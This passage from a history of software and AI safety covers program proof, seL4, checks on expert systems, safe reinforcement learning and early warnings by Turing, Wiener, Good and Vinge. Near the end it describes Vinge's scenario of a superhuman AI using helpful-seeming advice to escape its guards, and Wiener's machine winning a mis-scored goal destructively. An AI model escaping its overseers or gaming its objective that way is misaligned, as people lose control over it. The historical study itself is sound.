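Hoare's rule for such commands works backwards from the statement that should be true afterwards, "counter > 0". Replacing "counter" with its new value, "counter + 1", gives "counter + 1 > 0", which must be true beforehand. It is true whenever the counter is zero or more, so the triple holds.

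To prove a longer program correct, a programmer links triples together, so that the statement after one command is the statement before the next. Loops need an invariant, a statement that is true before and after each pass. For a loop that adds up a list of numbers, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. If it is true at the start and each pass preserves it, the final total is correct for a list of any length. The programmer must prove separately that the loop ends, because a triple only describes the result of a command that finishes.

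The proof about the counter is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a counter that can hold nothing above 255 may go back to zero, as one did in the Therac-25. Hoare's 1969 paper listed several ways a computer might handle a number that was too big. If the proof uses the rule that matches the machine, the programmer also has to prove that the counter is below 255 whenever the command runs. The attempt would fail if the counter could reach 255, and the programmer would know from the failure where to look.

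### Searching every state

Proofs like these take skill and patience. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, in the United States, published a more automatic method called model checking, which Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed independently in France. The engineer describes a design as a set of states and rules for moving between them, and gives a property that should always hold. A computer starts from the initial state and follows every permitted move until it finds no new states.

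A radiation machine with three turntable positions and a beam that can be off, weak or strong has nine possible states. An engineer can use a model checker to find out whether the machine can ever reach "strong beam, mirror in place". If it can, the model checker prints the sequence of moves that leads there. Model checking is especially useful for race conditions, because the computer tries every order of events, including orders that no tester would think of.

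Real designs have many more states. Each on/off switch can double the number, so 20 switches give about a million combinations and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1990, Clarke and others showed how to represent huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them one by one, and checked a design with more than 10^20 states. Chip makers became important users, including Intel, which had a strong reason to check its designs after a mistake in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost it $475 million in 1994.

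### The dispute over proof

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs could never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody would do that for the proof of a payroll program, because it would be extremely long and dull. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proof, called their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

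A better reply is that a person can write a long proof with a computer's help and have a small, separate program check every step, however tedious. Human readers also miss errors. In the late 1980s, John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke used a computer to check a published proof about keeping several computers' clocks in step, which matters for flight control. They found major flaws in it, although it had appeared in a leading journal.

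The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns a mathematical model of a program, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal that had published him, complaining that he had misrepresented what people in the field were trying to do.

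Fetzer was right about the logic, but the same objection applies to every engineering calculation. Calculating the strength of a bridge also relies on a model of steel. In practice, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a bridge builder can allow for a poor model by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, while software has no obvious equivalent. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes inside proofs, but not the mismatch between model and reality.

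The specification can also be wrong, as with the insulin pump. Writing a specification precisely enough for a proof may help someone notice a missing case, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### seL4

The dispute looked different once there was a large proof to examine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team based in Australia proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, also called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can disrupt every other program on the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembler, which is closer to the machine's own instructions.

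The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, and a second, more detailed version that included its data structures. They proved that the detailed version followed the abstract one, and then that the C code followed the detailed version. Model checking was not enough for this because it proves specific properties and the number of states to check grows too large (Heiser, 2019, *Verification and seL4*). The team instead guided a proof program by hand. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 on reusable tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2.

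Proving the C code correct uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a second type of processor had already uncovered. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misread specifications, or changes that someone had made in one place and forgotten to make in another. Many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The earlier stage of the proof had already led to about 500 changes to the specifications, roughly half because of bugs in the design.

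Klein and colleagues could then state that the kernel would never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, assuming that the hardware worked, the compiler translated the C code correctly, and there were no mistakes in the assembler code or in about 1,200 lines of start-up code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof now extends to the binary code on some types of processor, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware, and a cosmic ray can cause errors in a correct program even when the chip has no defects.

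Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's point that proving a kernel matches its specification only shows that the kernel has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the length of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to find its mistakes. That seems reasonable for a kernel, because its designers can define its purpose fairly completely.

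The work required is a bigger obstacle. Even leaving out the reusable tools, the proof took 11 person-years. At the same rate per line, a program with 10 million lines would need more than 12,000 person-years, and probably far more, because its parts would interact in more ways. Updating the proof after changes can also take a long time. The team wrote one simple new feature in a day and updated the proof in less than a week, but adding interrupts and other major features took up to two person-years of extra proof work. Still, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report maintaining the proof as the kernel evolved over almost a decade.

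Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often software fails after it has been proved correct. That year, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers, but six years of computer time turned up no wrong translations by the proved part of the CompCert compiler. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that had been proved correct. All 16 were in the specifications, the proof tools or the surrounding unproved code. These results suggest that the proved part of a program can usually be trusted, and that the remaining danger is roughly where Fetzer and the cynics had said it was.

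### How proof gained standing

Program proof had official backing long before seL4. Much of its early support came from American security agencies that wanted computers that wouldn't leak secrets, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). From 1983, a US government standard required a formal specification and a proof about the design for its highest security rating. NASA also funded research, because of flight control. Its contractors Knight and Gregory, in *On the Engineering of Crucial Software* (1983), judged ordinary software development inadequate where a failure could kill people. They wanted computers to generate programs, with human creativity removed from programming as far as possible.

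In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a draft standard that called for formal methods, including proof, in safety-critical software. The same year, Charter Technologies sued the ministry over its claim to have proved the design of the VIPER microprocessor. Critics said the proof covered only part of the design. MacKenzie and his colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a dispute over the meaning of proof would end up in court, but Charter went out of business before a court could decide the case.

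By 1991 program proof had its own methods, conferences and research posts, and governments were writing it into their standards. Floyd and Hoare had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Judged by the five marks of a serious field, program proof was well established when hardly anyone used the name "AI safety".

In a 1994 paper, MacKenzie also estimated that computers had played a part in about 1,100 accidental deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed about 30 of these deaths, or 3%, to software errors. Nearly all of those 30 occurred in the Therac-25 accidents or at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in the Patriot's timekeeping had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running.

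Three per cent may well be too low, because hospitals and companies often failed to report accidents or never learned that software had caused them. But Hoare himself came to think that he and his colleagues had overestimated the danger from bugs. In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he gave much of the credit to careful management, testing and programmers checking one another's work.

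MacKenzie attributed more than 90% of the computer-related deaths he studied to the way people and computers worked together. Proving that an autopilot follows the course it receives doesn't prevent an accident caused by the crew entering the wrong course.

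## Engineers study the safety of AI software, 1985 to 2009

In October 1985, Sheldon Baron and Carl Feehrer reported to NASA on how artificial intelligence might help airline crews. They expected the most useful programs to be those that diagnosed aircraft faults and those that advised pilots on matters such as fuel. No airliner carried such a program yet. Before one could, somebody would have to show it was safe enough, but the established ways of testing and proving software all began with a specification, which AI programs usually didn't have.

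NASA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to study how to check AI software. The same contract paid for checking the published proof about computer clocks. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) considered how well each of the usual methods for checking software would work for AI. He found only a few earlier papers on the subject.

### Why nobody could vouch for an expert system

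Rushby focused on expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. These are rule-based programs whose builders get most of the rules by interviewing an expert. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, searches for rules that fit the situation and applies them.

An accountant can work out what a payroll program's answers should be, but the only requirement for an expert system might be that it diagnose faults as well as the factory's experts do. Rushby pointed out that users might not notice when a program with such a vague requirement failed. A wrong diagnosis can look reasonable until somebody takes the engine apart or, in medicine, performs an autopsy.

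The way people built these programs made this worse. They tried a prototype on some cases, added a rule whenever it got one wrong, and stopped when it seemed to work. Experts often can't describe accurately how they reach their judgments, so many of the rules were doubtful to begin with. Each new rule could also change the answers to old cases, and some systems had more than 5,000 rules.

Expert systems could also be unstable. Several rules often fit a case at once, and the inference engine had to pick one. If it picked the rule that mentioned the most symptoms, one extra symptom, even an irrelevant one, could change which rule it picked and lead to a very different diagnosis. Even after a program handled 100 test cases correctly, testers therefore had little reason to trust it on a case almost the same as one of them. Some inference engines also skipped a logical check to save time, so they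 could draw conclusions that didn't follow from their rules.

Rushby quotes Christopher Green and Marlene Keyes, who in 1987 described a "vicious circle". Customers didn't require anyone to verify expert systems because nobody knew how, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because customers didn't require it.

When developers did run tests, the tests could be poor. A program called R1 worked out how to assemble orders for VAX computers. Its testers planned to give it 50 orders at a time until a panel of 12 experts was satisfied. Instead, they used the ten most recent orders each time and approved R1 after five rounds. A year later, an expert was still reviewing its work and changing 40% to 50% of its configurations. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and the experts had disagreed about the right answers. A badly configured computer is mostly a nuisance, but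 Rushby was writing about programs for cockpits, where errors could be dangerous.

### How badly a program may perform

Rushby got around the missing specification by dividing it into parts. He used the term service requirements for the ordinary things customers want from an AI program, such as a response within two seconds or a particular output format. Engineers could specify and test these as they would for any other software. Competency requirements concern the program's knowledge and skill. He divided them into desired competency, which is how well the program should perform, and minimum competency, which is the worst performance allowed.

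His example was SRI's Automated Air Load Planning System, which planned how to load tanks, helicopters and other army equipment onto transport aircraft. Sometimes the crew would drop the equipment by parachute. It was hard to define the best loading plan, and harder to tell whether a particular plan was the best. But every plan had to keep the aircraft balanced, even while the crew moved heavy equipment towards the door and after each piece fell out. A separate program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage:

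centre of gravity = sum of (weight × position) / total weight.

The numbers in this example are invented. An empty aircraft weighs 40 tonnes and has its balance point in the middle. It carries two 4-tonne vehicles, one 5 metres in front of the balance point and one 5 metres behind it. The door is 10 metres behind the balance point. The centre of gravity must stay within 1 metre of the balance point. A minus sign means "behind".

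| Stage | Calculation | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles in place | (4 × 5 − 4 × 5) / 48 | 0 m |
| Rear vehicle at the door | (4 × 5 − 4 × 10) / 48 | −0.42 m |
| Rear vehicle gone | (4 × 5) / 44 | 0.45 m |
| Front vehicle at the door | (−4 × 10) / 44 | −0.91 m |
| Both vehicles gone | 0 / 40 | 0 m |

This plan barely passes. To save time, the planning program might instead have the crew move both vehicles to the door before dropping either. The centre of gravity would then be at −80/48, or 1.67 metres behind the balance point, and the checking program would reject the plan.

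The checking program does not depend on how the planning program found its answer. Because the checking program is short and its specification is a formula, an engineer can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. The planning program may still be messy, but the aircraft's balance no longer depends on it. Rushby thought that formal limits on how badly an AI program could perform might do more to get it accepted for serious uses than informal evidence of how well it usually performed. Developers now put runtime checks around much larger AI models on a similar principle.

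The approach has limits. If a soldier enters the wrong weight for a tank, the checking program will approve a dangerous plan. The approach also requires a safe option when the program rejects a plan. The crew can wait on the ground for another loading plan, but a program that is flying the aircraft can't just stop. Someone must also be able to define minimum competency, which is fairly easy for balance and much harder for diagnosis, where a dangerous answer and a good one may look alike. Rushby claimed only that people could sometimes define it precisely. He was most hopeful about programs that look for the best solution to a problem, because checking that a solution is allowed can be easy even when finding the best one is hard.

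Some engineers instead used AI as a safety checker. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) described a safety module in which a set of rules checked that the rest of the system was behaving safely. Austrian railways put a signalling system with a similar design into service about two years later. Using AI to make another system safe doesn't show that the AI itself is safe, although engineers can at least read a list of signalling rules.

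### Comparing programs with experts

Often the only available standard for desired competency was a human expert. The best-known comparison involved MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. The researchers mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, ranging from students to medical faculty, and asked a panel of experts to judge them all without knowing the source of each. Rushby reports that the experts judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations correct and that none of the nine people scored above 62.5%.

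Eight experts each judged ten cases, so the percentages come from 80 judgments, and MYCIN beat the best of the nine people by two judgments. This is decent evidence that MYCIN chose antibiotics about as well as a specialist for cases like these, but very weak evidence about its safety. A test of ten cases can easily miss a mistake that affects one patient in a hundred, and the scoring treated a slightly inferior drug and a fatal one as equally wrong. In Rushby's terms, the test measured desired competency but not minimum competency.

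Human experts could also be a low standard. When experts predicted the grades of students at the University of Oregon, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.37 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave 0.60. Rushby suggested that an expert system should at least beat such a simple formula. In the only direct comparison he knew of, predicting the severity of hailstorms from radar images, an expert system scored 0.38 and the best formula scored 0.36. A formula that anyone can check by hand may be the safer choice when it does nearly as well, though it won't account for exceptional cases.

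Rushby recommended that for critical uses, developers should abandon expert systems that had no causal model behind their rules. A causal model of an engine would describe how its parts affect one another, so an engineer could check the rules against it. In *Formal verification of AI software*, Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then looked for ways to prove that expert systems met formal specifications, and identified two kinds of specification that could work. One lists conditions that any answer must satisfy, like the limits on the aircraft's balance. The other is a model to be run in reverse. For example, if a model of an engine predicts the symptoms of each fault, a diagnosis is correct when it names a fault that would produce the observed symptoms. They also formally defined consistency, since a set of rules might otherwise imply both that an engine is on fire and that it isn't. Both kinds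 of specification require somebody to understand the subject well enough to write down the conditions or the model, and people often used expert systems for subjects that nobody understood that well.

### Programs that do harm by following orders

Most expert systems gave advice, but by the early 1990s AI researchers were also building agents, programs that act on their own to reach a goal. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", agents that carried out orders on computers. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that an agent could carry out an order successfully and do damage in the process. For example, a softbot told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files. The title refers to a rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being.

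They proposed giving an agent a list of constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement about the world. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step j and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

W₀ describes the world before the agent starts, and Wⱼ describes it after the agent's jth action. The symbol θ fills in particular items, such as the name of a file, and ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. So if C is true of a particular item at the start, it must still be true of that item after every action.

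For the disk, C is "f is on the backup tape, or f is still a file", where f can be any file name. Suppose paper.tex isn't on the tape. C is true of paper.tex at the start, because it is still a file. Deleting it would make C false, so the agent may not delete it.

The definition forbids only new damage. If the constraint is that certain files should stay private, and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private again. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, so the constraints can never conflict.

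While the agent is making its plan, it checks each action against each constraint before adding the action. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options:

1. It can add the action anyway if the effect in question was already true at the start.
2. If the action does harm only under certain conditions, it can make sure that those conditions don't hold.
3. It can take some other step that keeps the constraint true.
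4. It can drop the action and look for another plan.

Only the last two help with paper.tex. The agent can copy the file to tape before deleting it, or leave it alone and look for space elsewhere. If it can free enough space only by destroying files that it can't copy, it must refuse the order. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, restore(C), which lets an agent disturb things if it puts them back by the end. For example, it might expand a compressed file to read it and then compress it again. A direct order overrides "restore" but not "dont-disturb".

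These checks are quick. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, but an agent that maximizes its score may have to examine every possible plan. Their simpler method doesn't let the agent weigh a small harm against a large benefit. They recognized that achieving a goal can require some harm, but they had no quick way for an agent to work out how much to accept.

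Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state of the world, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that its actions have completely predictable effects. These assumptions roughly hold on a computer with little other activity, but they obviously don't hold on a road. Somebody also has to think of the constraints. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A constraint about keeping the highway clear would prevent this, but only if the robot's owner had thought to include one. Hazard analysis has the same weakness. Weld and Etzioni closed by asking, but not answering, how the safety of agents related to software safety. They cited Leveson's 1986 survey, so at least some AI researchers knew about the engineers' work.

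### Factories, trenches and hospitals

In factories, a late answer from a program could be as dangerous as a wrong one. An expert system might search its rules for a tenth of a second one time and ten seconds the next, which is too unpredictable if a valve has to close within one second. Mike Rodd, an engineer in Swansea, Wales, worked on AI for controlling industrial machinery, and Rodd and Suski (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control*, published the proceedings of a workshop held there in 1988. Jones and Rodd (1994), in *An Approach to the Design of Expert Systems for Hard Real-Time Control*, examined tools designed to meet such deadlines and concluded that they still did not fully provide the reliability and guaranteed response times that control systems needed. They proposed a simpler system that could run redundant copies of its software. Rodd asked the more general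 question in "Safe AI: is this possible?", a paper he presented in 1994 and published in a journal in 1995.

Researchers at Lancaster University built LUCIE, a robot excavator that used AI to dig trenches on its own. *Safety critical systems for robot excavation* describes how they began work on its safety systems, turning to international standards on industrial robots. *Safety critical aspects of real-time expert systems* (Malcolm, 1991) reports on a research programme that brought together AI researchers and software engineers because the two groups approached safety-critical systems so differently.

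The longest effort of this kind was in medicine. John Fox, a psychologist by training, began working on medical AI in the 1970s and joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in 1981. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, *John Fox on AI safety*, he recalls starting a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) in the early 1990s. It aimed to develop a general design for AI systems that would make decisions and carry out plans at least as safely as competent people. In 2000 he and Subrata Das published a book about the approach, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*.

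Fox and Das thought hazard analysis at the design stage was not enough, and wanted the program itself to check for hazards during treatment. In cancer treatment, for example, a drug that is normally safe can be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys have been damaged by an earlier drug, and there are far too many combinations of drugs and illnesses for engineers to list in advance. Fox's colleague Peter Hammond studied written plans for cancer treatment and drew general safety rules from them, such as not giving a drug that would make another drug's side effects worse. One such rule covers thousands of combinations, whereas Weld and Etzioni's agent needed its user to spell out what it must not disturb. But the rule only works if the program has accurate information about both drugs' side effects, and Fox acknowledged that an AI system's medical knowledge could be wrong. He also worried that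 doctors who relied on such systems might lose their own skills.

### Neural networks

A neural network is harder to understand than even an expert system with 5,000 rules, because it has no rules to read. It consists of many simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine how much each result affects the next. In 1995, American regulators approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to pick out suspicious cells in cervical smears that a person had already judged normal. A technician then looked at those cells, so the network could miss a cancer but couldn't diagnose one by itself.

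A neural network whose weights are fixed after training is as repeatable as any other program, so engineers can estimate its reliability by testing it. The estimate is only useful if the test cases resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. In 1994 the British researcher Christopher Bishop suggested measuring how common each new input would have been among the training examples, and not relying on the network when the input was too unusual. He tried this on a network that measured the mixture of oil, water and gas in a pipeline. The method does not catch a network's errors on familiar inputs.

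In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a report it had commissioned from Paulo Lisboa on the industrial use of safety-related neural networks. Two years later, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, at the University of York, wrote that a safety case for a neural network would have to show that the network had learned the right function, behaved predictably and repeatably, tolerated faults in its inputs, and did not produce hazardous outputs.

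These criteria listed what developers needed evidence for but did not supply the evidence. Developers can easily show that a network with fixed weights always produces the same output from the same input. Showing that no input produces a hazardous output is much harder, because even a small image has more possible versions than anyone could test. Kurd and Kelly later worked on a type of network that could learn only within limits that engineers set using readable rules. A safety case could then rely on those limits, much as a safety case for the loading planner could rely on the program that checked the aircraft's balance.

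Many practising safety engineers preferred to keep AI out of safety-critical products. In the autumn of 2000, members of a mailing list on safety-critical systems, including Leveson and Littlewood, discussed self-driving cars. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* repeated the advice that several members had given to anyone who had to put AI into a safety-critical product at the time. They should first try to redesign the product without AI, then, if the customer wouldn't allow that, isolate the AI or fit interlocks that did not depend on it, and leave the project if that was impossible. Peter Ladkin, another member, thought professional codes of conduct supported this, and that a customer who could find no safety analyst would "either have to give up, or face jail".

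Harper, a PhD student working on robots, thought the engineers had put too much effort into describing designs without mistakes and too little into working out which behaviour would be safe. Engineers can use physics to determine much of what is safe for an aircraft or a brake, but nobody had an equally good theory of intelligent behaviour. Harper argued that safety researchers needed to develop one.

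IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, took a position similar to the mailing list's. Published in parts from 1998, it sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, with level 4 requiring the lowest chance of a dangerous failure. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it advised against using AI for fault correction, which means letting a program work out for itself how to respond to a fault, though developers could still do so if they justified it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the standard's methods cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, which includes most trained networks. He thinks ordinary methods work for most software based on explicit rules. This is a more favourable view of expert systems than Rushby's in 1988, perhaps because engineers can now compare them with neural networks, which are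 harder to analyse.

The entry in IEC 61508 is good evidence that the official rules of safety engineering addressed AI by 1998. The entry may also have helped to keep Green and Keyes's circle going, since a company has less reason to pay for research into using AI safely when using AI goes against a standard.

### Systems that keep learning

Some neural networks continue to change while they are in use. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter that used a network of this kind to adjust its controls. Ladkin writes that the network was meant to let pilots fly normally after losing some of the aircraft's control surfaces, for example to battle damage, and to perform some manoeuvres better than the standard controls allowed. An ordinary control program relies on a description of an intact aircraft, so it may respond badly once part of a wing is missing. A network that learns in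 flight can adapt to the damage.

Such a network may behave differently at the end of a flight than at the start, so testers have to check how it learns as well as what it has learned. NASA's engineers simulated many flights with randomly chosen conditions. The real flights took place over thinly populated desert with a pilot on board.

Engineers hoped to prove that the learning would remain stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves a bit like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every movement takes the ball lower, it must stay in the bowl, so there is no need to calculate its exact path. In 2018, *AI and safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, reviewed what was known about neural networks in flight control. It gave a "maybe" to networks that had finished training, provided that engineers could find Lyapunov functions for them, and a "no" to networks that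 kept learning in flight.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had a related problem because their programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score. A program learning to control a gas turbine this way may try something that destroys the turbine. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed judging each action by its worst possible result instead of its average one. This is very cautious, and a program that accounts for every remote possibility may do very little.

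Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto found a less restrictive method in 2002. They used a Lyapunov function to limit the program to actions that would each bring the system closer to its goal. The program could then experiment freely, because any action it chose would be safe. Their tests included a simulated pendulum, whose physics they knew. In 2008 Alexander Hans and colleagues at Siemens and elsewhere worked on a simulated gas turbine and gave the program a backup controller that could bring the turbine back from a state close to danger. Both methods need reliable knowledge of the machine before learning starts, which is most of what Harper had said was missing for intelligent systems in general.

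### How far the work spread

By 2009, engineers had been studying the safety of AI software for more than 20 years. They had named the problem, defined some of the hazards and developed methods for handling a few of them. Rushby was a recognised researcher, and NASA paid for his work. By the first of the five marks of a serious field, AI safety in the broad sense dates back at least to 1988.

Some of these ideas also reached staff at NASA and IBM, who began teaching developers how to check expert systems in the early 1990s. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, describe a four-day course that covered more than 50 techniques. When they later advised two NASA projects, they recommended "minimum competency" and divided requirements into competency and service, as Rushby had. Specialists could also meet at a 1991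 workshop on testing expert systems, held at the main American AI conference.

Getting developers to use these methods was harder. French and his colleagues had surveyed projects in government and industry and found that fewer than half had any written requirements. When they contacted some of their students several weeks after the course, most had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. One of the two NASA project teams they advised drafted some documents but didn't follow the rest of the plan as well as French and his colleagues had hoped, and the other never reached the stage of checking whether its programs were correct. French and his colleagues called their results "moderately successful at best".

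Fox was disappointed too. By 2014 his group's technology was in clinical use, but he told MIRI, an institute concerned about superhuman AI, that active safety management had not caught on as widely as it needed to. He had expected AI companies to accept a duty to show that their products were safe, as drug companies must, but now called that expectation naive. In his experience, companies concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and most AI researchers regarded safety as irrelevant to their work or as science fiction. He concluded that AI would probably need regulation like that for medicines.

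The work was also scattered among aviation, medicine, robotics and process control, and much of it concerned expert systems, which went out of fashion during the 1990s. Learning systems then brought the problem back in a harder form. *Safe AI* (2022) describes traditional safety engineering as coming to a turning point, as it moves from predictable systems in well-defined settings to autonomous ones that learn. Some of the early research did continue, on safe reinforcement learning and on safety cases for neural networks. But the researchers did not form a single community that read one another's work, and few people could have made a career specifically in AI safety.

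Nearly all of this research also assumed that designers would choose a system's goal and that the system would have no reason to resist correction. The dangers it considered were wrong rules, unfamiliar inputs, slow answers, and incomplete orders. Weld and Etzioni came closest to the modern alignment problem, because their softbot did what its user said instead of what the user wanted, but they fixed this by adding constraints that the softbot would always obey. The work still counts as AI safety in the broad sense. Fox thought that established methods such as hazard and operability studies were probably good enough for simple household robots. But he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a machine with general intelligence, because people would expect it to deal with hazards its designers could not foresee.

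## Warnings about superhuman machines, and the first institutes, 1951 to 2014

People worried about machines more capable than their makers before anyone had built a computer. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry to fiction by Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920). Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were evolving quickly and would one day rule over people.

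Some of the founders of computing took the idea of superhuman machines seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) argued that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He expected machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that year, he considered whether people could stay in charge by cutting off the power at the right moments. He thought the danger was remote but still worth worrying about.

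### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener gave a more specific reason to worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was an American mathematician who worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

One of Wiener's main examples was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up measures such as the number of pieces ahead and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews old games and changes the weights to fit the ones that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could clearly outplay its programmer. Nobody had chosen the final weights, so the programmer might not know why the program made a particular move. Wiener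 thought people could probably work out the reason eventually, but perhaps long after the machine had acted.

He then imagined a learning machine that decided when to launch nuclear missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring in those games left out something the country cared about, the machine might find a way to win on points that also destroyed the country. In a milder example, a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than it can sell.

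Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) credits him with an early version of the modern alignment problem. The bottle factory illustrates only the half of his warning about purpose, since its owner has months to notice the bottles piling up. The missiles are more dangerous because nobody can call them back.

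Wiener also saw why an off switch might not be enough. People with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but can't feel where their legs are, so they fall over. Similarly, the supervisor of a fast machine may have a working switch but not find out in time that it needs pressing. Half a century later, Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control relied on the same idea.

Arthur Samuel had written the checkers program at IBM, and he had reported in 1959 that in 8 or 10 hours it could learn to play better than he did. He nevertheless published a refutation of Wiener in September 1960 in *Science*, which had printed Wiener's article. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that somebody hasn't put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's,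 or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's.

Samuel was right that these machines had no will of their own, but Wiener's examples don't require one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what the owner programmed it to do. Subsidiary intentions can also cause trouble, because a programmer may not foresee everything that follows from a goal.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a reasonable judgment of what computers had done by 1981. But in the same comments Samuel criticised Wiener for complacency in 1952, when Wiener expected computers to remain far simpler than brains. That mistake is a reason not to judge future machines by present ones, and so not to apply Samuel's reassurance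 to later machines.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

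Whether there would be an explosion depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If later designs are no harder, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. But if each design takes twice as much work as the last, every generation takes two years and there is no explosion. Good's argument shows that the machines could keep improving, but not how fast.

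Good recommended building an ultraintelligent machine more than he warned against it. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Much of the rest concerns how brains store memories and meanings. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century. According to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Good changed his mind in old age and suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

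Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence: such a machine would not be anybody's tool. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years to devise helpful advice that also led to its escape. He also doubted that bans would work, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a ban would just let somebody else get there first.

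NASA had paid for Rushby's report on AI software only five years earlier. Neither piece of work seems to have influenced the other.

### Why no research followed

These warnings gave researchers little to work on. Wiener advised scientists to use their imagination about where new technology might lead, and Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it. An engineer in 1965 could draw a fault tree for a missile and look up how often its parts failed, but there was no ultraintelligent machine to study and no agreed description of what one would be like.

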